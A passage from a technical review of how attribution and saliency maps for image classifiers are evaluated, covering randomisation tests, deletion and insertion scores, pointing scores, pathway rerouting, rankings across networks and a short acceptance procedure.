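where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that draws random speckle gets an excellent score. Noisy gradients benefit from the same effect.

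A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of VGG-16 and randomised everything above layer 12, the LRP maps still correctly showed water, grass and skin as irrelevant. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry information around a randomised layer, so the class scores before and after randomisation can remain correlated, and a map that changed completely would then be wrong.

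Preparing the maps differently can change whether a method passes the test. Binder and colleagues cite research in which Integrated Gradients failed when the maps showed only absolute values, but passed when they kept their signs.

These objections weaken the weight test more than the class test. Maps for different classes should share some features, because background that the network ignores should be dark in every map. But if one region supports "cat" and another supports "dog", nearly identical maps for the two classes cannot both be right. The cosine test also avoids the objection about preserved features, since it measures the backward rule directly, without changing the weights.

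These rules tend to reproduce the input, even with random weights. Zheng and colleagues offer this as another explanation for why the same methods fail the weight test but do well when parts of the image are covered. The map hardly changes when the weights do, but it still marks strong image features, and covering those features disrupts the prediction. On this reading, the map shows what information the network took from the image, not how much each pixel counted towards the class.

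The map may also look similar even though the computation behind it has changed. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, and measure the distance between two such sets. The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no paths. When the researchers randomised the weights, the distance rose at the first changed layer and levelled off near its value for a fully random network. Yet on ViT-B/16, the maps from an αβ rule kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals even after full randomisation. Different paths had ended at many of the same pixels. This still counts as a failure, because a user who sees only the map cannot tell the trained network from the random one.

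### Deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion test whether the pixels a map ranks highest control the output. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For example, if replacing the highest-ranked quarter, half and three quarters of the pixels leaves class probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the deletion score is their average, 0.2. If replacing the same fractions of the lowest-ranked pixels leaves 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the insertion score is 0.7.

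Both scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels and on the texture of the map, and both can reward suppressor variables. To test the effect of texture, Muzellec and colleagues scored 1,000 maps with a smooth blob in a random place and 1,000 maps with the same values scattered over the picture as speckle. The last column gives the fidelity score, the correlation measure from the FORGrad tests.

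| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.390 |
| Random speckle | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.310 |
| Random smooth blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.140 |

The fidelity score favours fine detail, so it can penalise a correction just for smoothing the map. Muzellec and colleagues see no such bias in insertion minus deletion, which is close to zero for both random speckle and random blobs. Deletion alone does have a similar bias, as random speckle scored almost as well as the gradient. This is probably because deleting scattered pixels damages textures across the whole image, while deleting a random blob may remove only empty background.

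The two scores can therefore rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders. Zhang and McMillan measured both on 3,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 |
| Map optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 |

In this table, each increase in the insertion score comes with a worse deletion score. A paper could make either end of the table look best by reporting only one of the two scores.

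Retraining the network on altered images does not detect class insensitivity. Sixt and colleagues cite a retraining study in which Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation performed equally poorly, both worse than a random ranking, even though only Guided Backpropagation converges.

### Pointing scores

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the labelled object. It is easy to pass because objects in photographs tend to be large and central. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (August 2026) calculated in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that the box covered an average of 59 per cent of the picture across their 1,000 images. A random point therefore lands inside the box more often than not. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so the test barely distinguished them.

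A stricter version of the pointing test measures what share of the attribution lies within the object's exact outline. The average outline covered 18 per cent of the picture, so a random map would score 18 per cent on average. No method exceeded 60 per cent on any network. Grad-CAM had perfect pointing scores on three transformers, but only 51, 60 and 55 per cent of its attribution lay within the outline.

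Tied pixels can also raise a map's pointing score. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of neighbouring pixels, had the best pointing score in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests, 0.961. It gives every pixel in a group the same value, so many pixels tie for the highest value, and the test counted a hit if any of them lay on the object. When the researchers drew one of the tied pixels at random instead, KernelSHAP no longer had the best score.

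Even the stricter version penalises a map for showing background that the network uses, so a correction that removes such background will improve the score while hiding evidence.

### High scores through a different route

Zhang and McMillan optimised maps for insertion, but the maps reached their high scores through internal features that had not supported the original prediction. The researchers call this "pathway rerouting" and use two tests to detect it.

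The channel test works as follows:

1. Run the original image and switch off channels in the last convolutional block one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the class probability most.
2. Stop when the probability has fallen below half its original value.
3. Repeat the insertion test with these channels switched off throughout, and divide the new score by the ordinary one.

A low ratio means the score depends on the channels behind the original prediction. On ResNet-50, the ratio was 0.822 for maps optimised for insertion and between 0.382 and 0.458 for the other methods. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left the scores almost unchanged, so general damage to the network did not cause the drop.

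The blank-input test uses the black images described earlier. They contain no evidence, so any success in producing the chosen class comes from patterns that the masking process created. The next table compares the results of both tests on VGG-16 and includes a one-sided version of ClipGrad, which blocks only some of the changes that the strict version blocks.

| Method | Insertion score kept without the original channels | Black images that produced the chosen class |
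|---|---|---|
| Optimised for insertion alone | 79% | 94.7% |
| ClipGrad, one-sided | 42% | 95.2% |
| ClipGrad, strict | 36% | 0.1% |

The one-sided version looks normal in the channel test but fails the black-image test, so neither test can replace the other. A version of the channel test that hides patches was even less decisive on the transformer DeiT-Small. The optimised maps kept 45 per cent of their score and AttnLRP's kept 47 per cent, although black images produced the chosen class in 99.5 per cent of cases.

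Zhang and McMillan note that the ratio has no threshold that separates a faithful map from an unfaithful one. The ratio also depends on how the test disables a channel, because setting activations to zero can put the network in an unnatural state. The black-image test is easier to interpret, but it applies only to methods that optimise a mask or an altered image, not to those that use a single backward pass.

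### Rankings that change with the network and the metric

A correction that works on one network may fail on another. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, from ResNet-50 to recent transformers, and ranked the methods by pointing score on each network. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) had already found that LRP's results depended on the architecture, and that it could localise objects better than any other method only with carefully chosen rules and settings.

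Grad-CAM and VarGrad show how much the network and the measure matter:

| Network | Peak inside box, Grad-CAM | Peak inside box, VarGrad | Attribution on object, Grad-CAM | Attribution on object, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

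On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box less often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's attention, which spreads information across the whole image and leaves the final features too uniform for Grad-CAM to locate the object.

The researchers' faithfulness measure, which correlated attributions with changes in the output, could not rank the methods. The averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while the typical variation between images was about 0.23, and a statistical test showed no evidence of a difference between methods. This may partly reflect the settings. The researchers ran 20 alterations per image instead of the software's usual 100, and they converted every map to absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class.

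Stability can also be misleading, because a correction that erased everything would be perfectly stable. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat.

Zimmermann and colleagues tuned each method on 50 images and tested it on 565 others. Their routing method adapts the αβ rule so that relevance concentrates on the strongest paths. The best result for each measure on ViT-B/16 came from a different method:

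| Method | Attribution on object (higher is better) | Pointing (higher is better) | Deletion of the top 20% (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted routing | **0.711** | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | **0.961** | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | **6.43** | 0.456 |
| αβ rule, α = 2 | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | **0.166** |
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |

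These settings favoured localisation. When the researchers tuned the routing method for faithfulness instead, its deletion score improved to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. Changing how strongly relevance concentrates also had a larger effect than choosing between the leading methods. It moved the share of attribution on the object from 0.723 to 0.461, while the adapted method led AttnLRP by only 0.067. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that sharper maps can leave out background evidence that the network used.

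### A short acceptance procedure

No single score is enough to accept a corrected map, so the tests need different weaknesses. The uncorrected map should go through the same tests for comparison.

1. **Set the question.** Decide whether the map should show what the model depends on or what is associated with the class, and choose the measures before looking at the results.
2. **Change the class.** Compute maps for two competing classes, preferably on pictures that contain both objects. Reject a correction that makes them nearly identical.
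3. **Change the weights.** Randomise the last layer, then the whole network. Treat a map that stays the same as a failure, but do not rank the maps that change.
4. **Test what the correction removed.** Find the regions whose scores fell most, alter them in the image and compare the effect with control regions of the same size. If the output changes more, the correction may have hidden evidence. Altering the whole disturbance shows whether it was only a distractor.
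5. **Measure deletion and insertion together.** Use at least two ways of filling the gaps, and images that played no part in the tuning. Include random speckle, a smooth central blob and an edge filter as controls.
6. **Plant a known cue.** Train a copy of the network on images with an added mark, confirm that its output depends on the mark, and check that the corrected map still shows it.
7. **Check for rerouting.** If the method optimises its maps against the network's output, try it on black images and run the channel test.
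8. **Repeat the tests after any change of network.** Keep the uncorrected map available, so that users can see what the correction took away.
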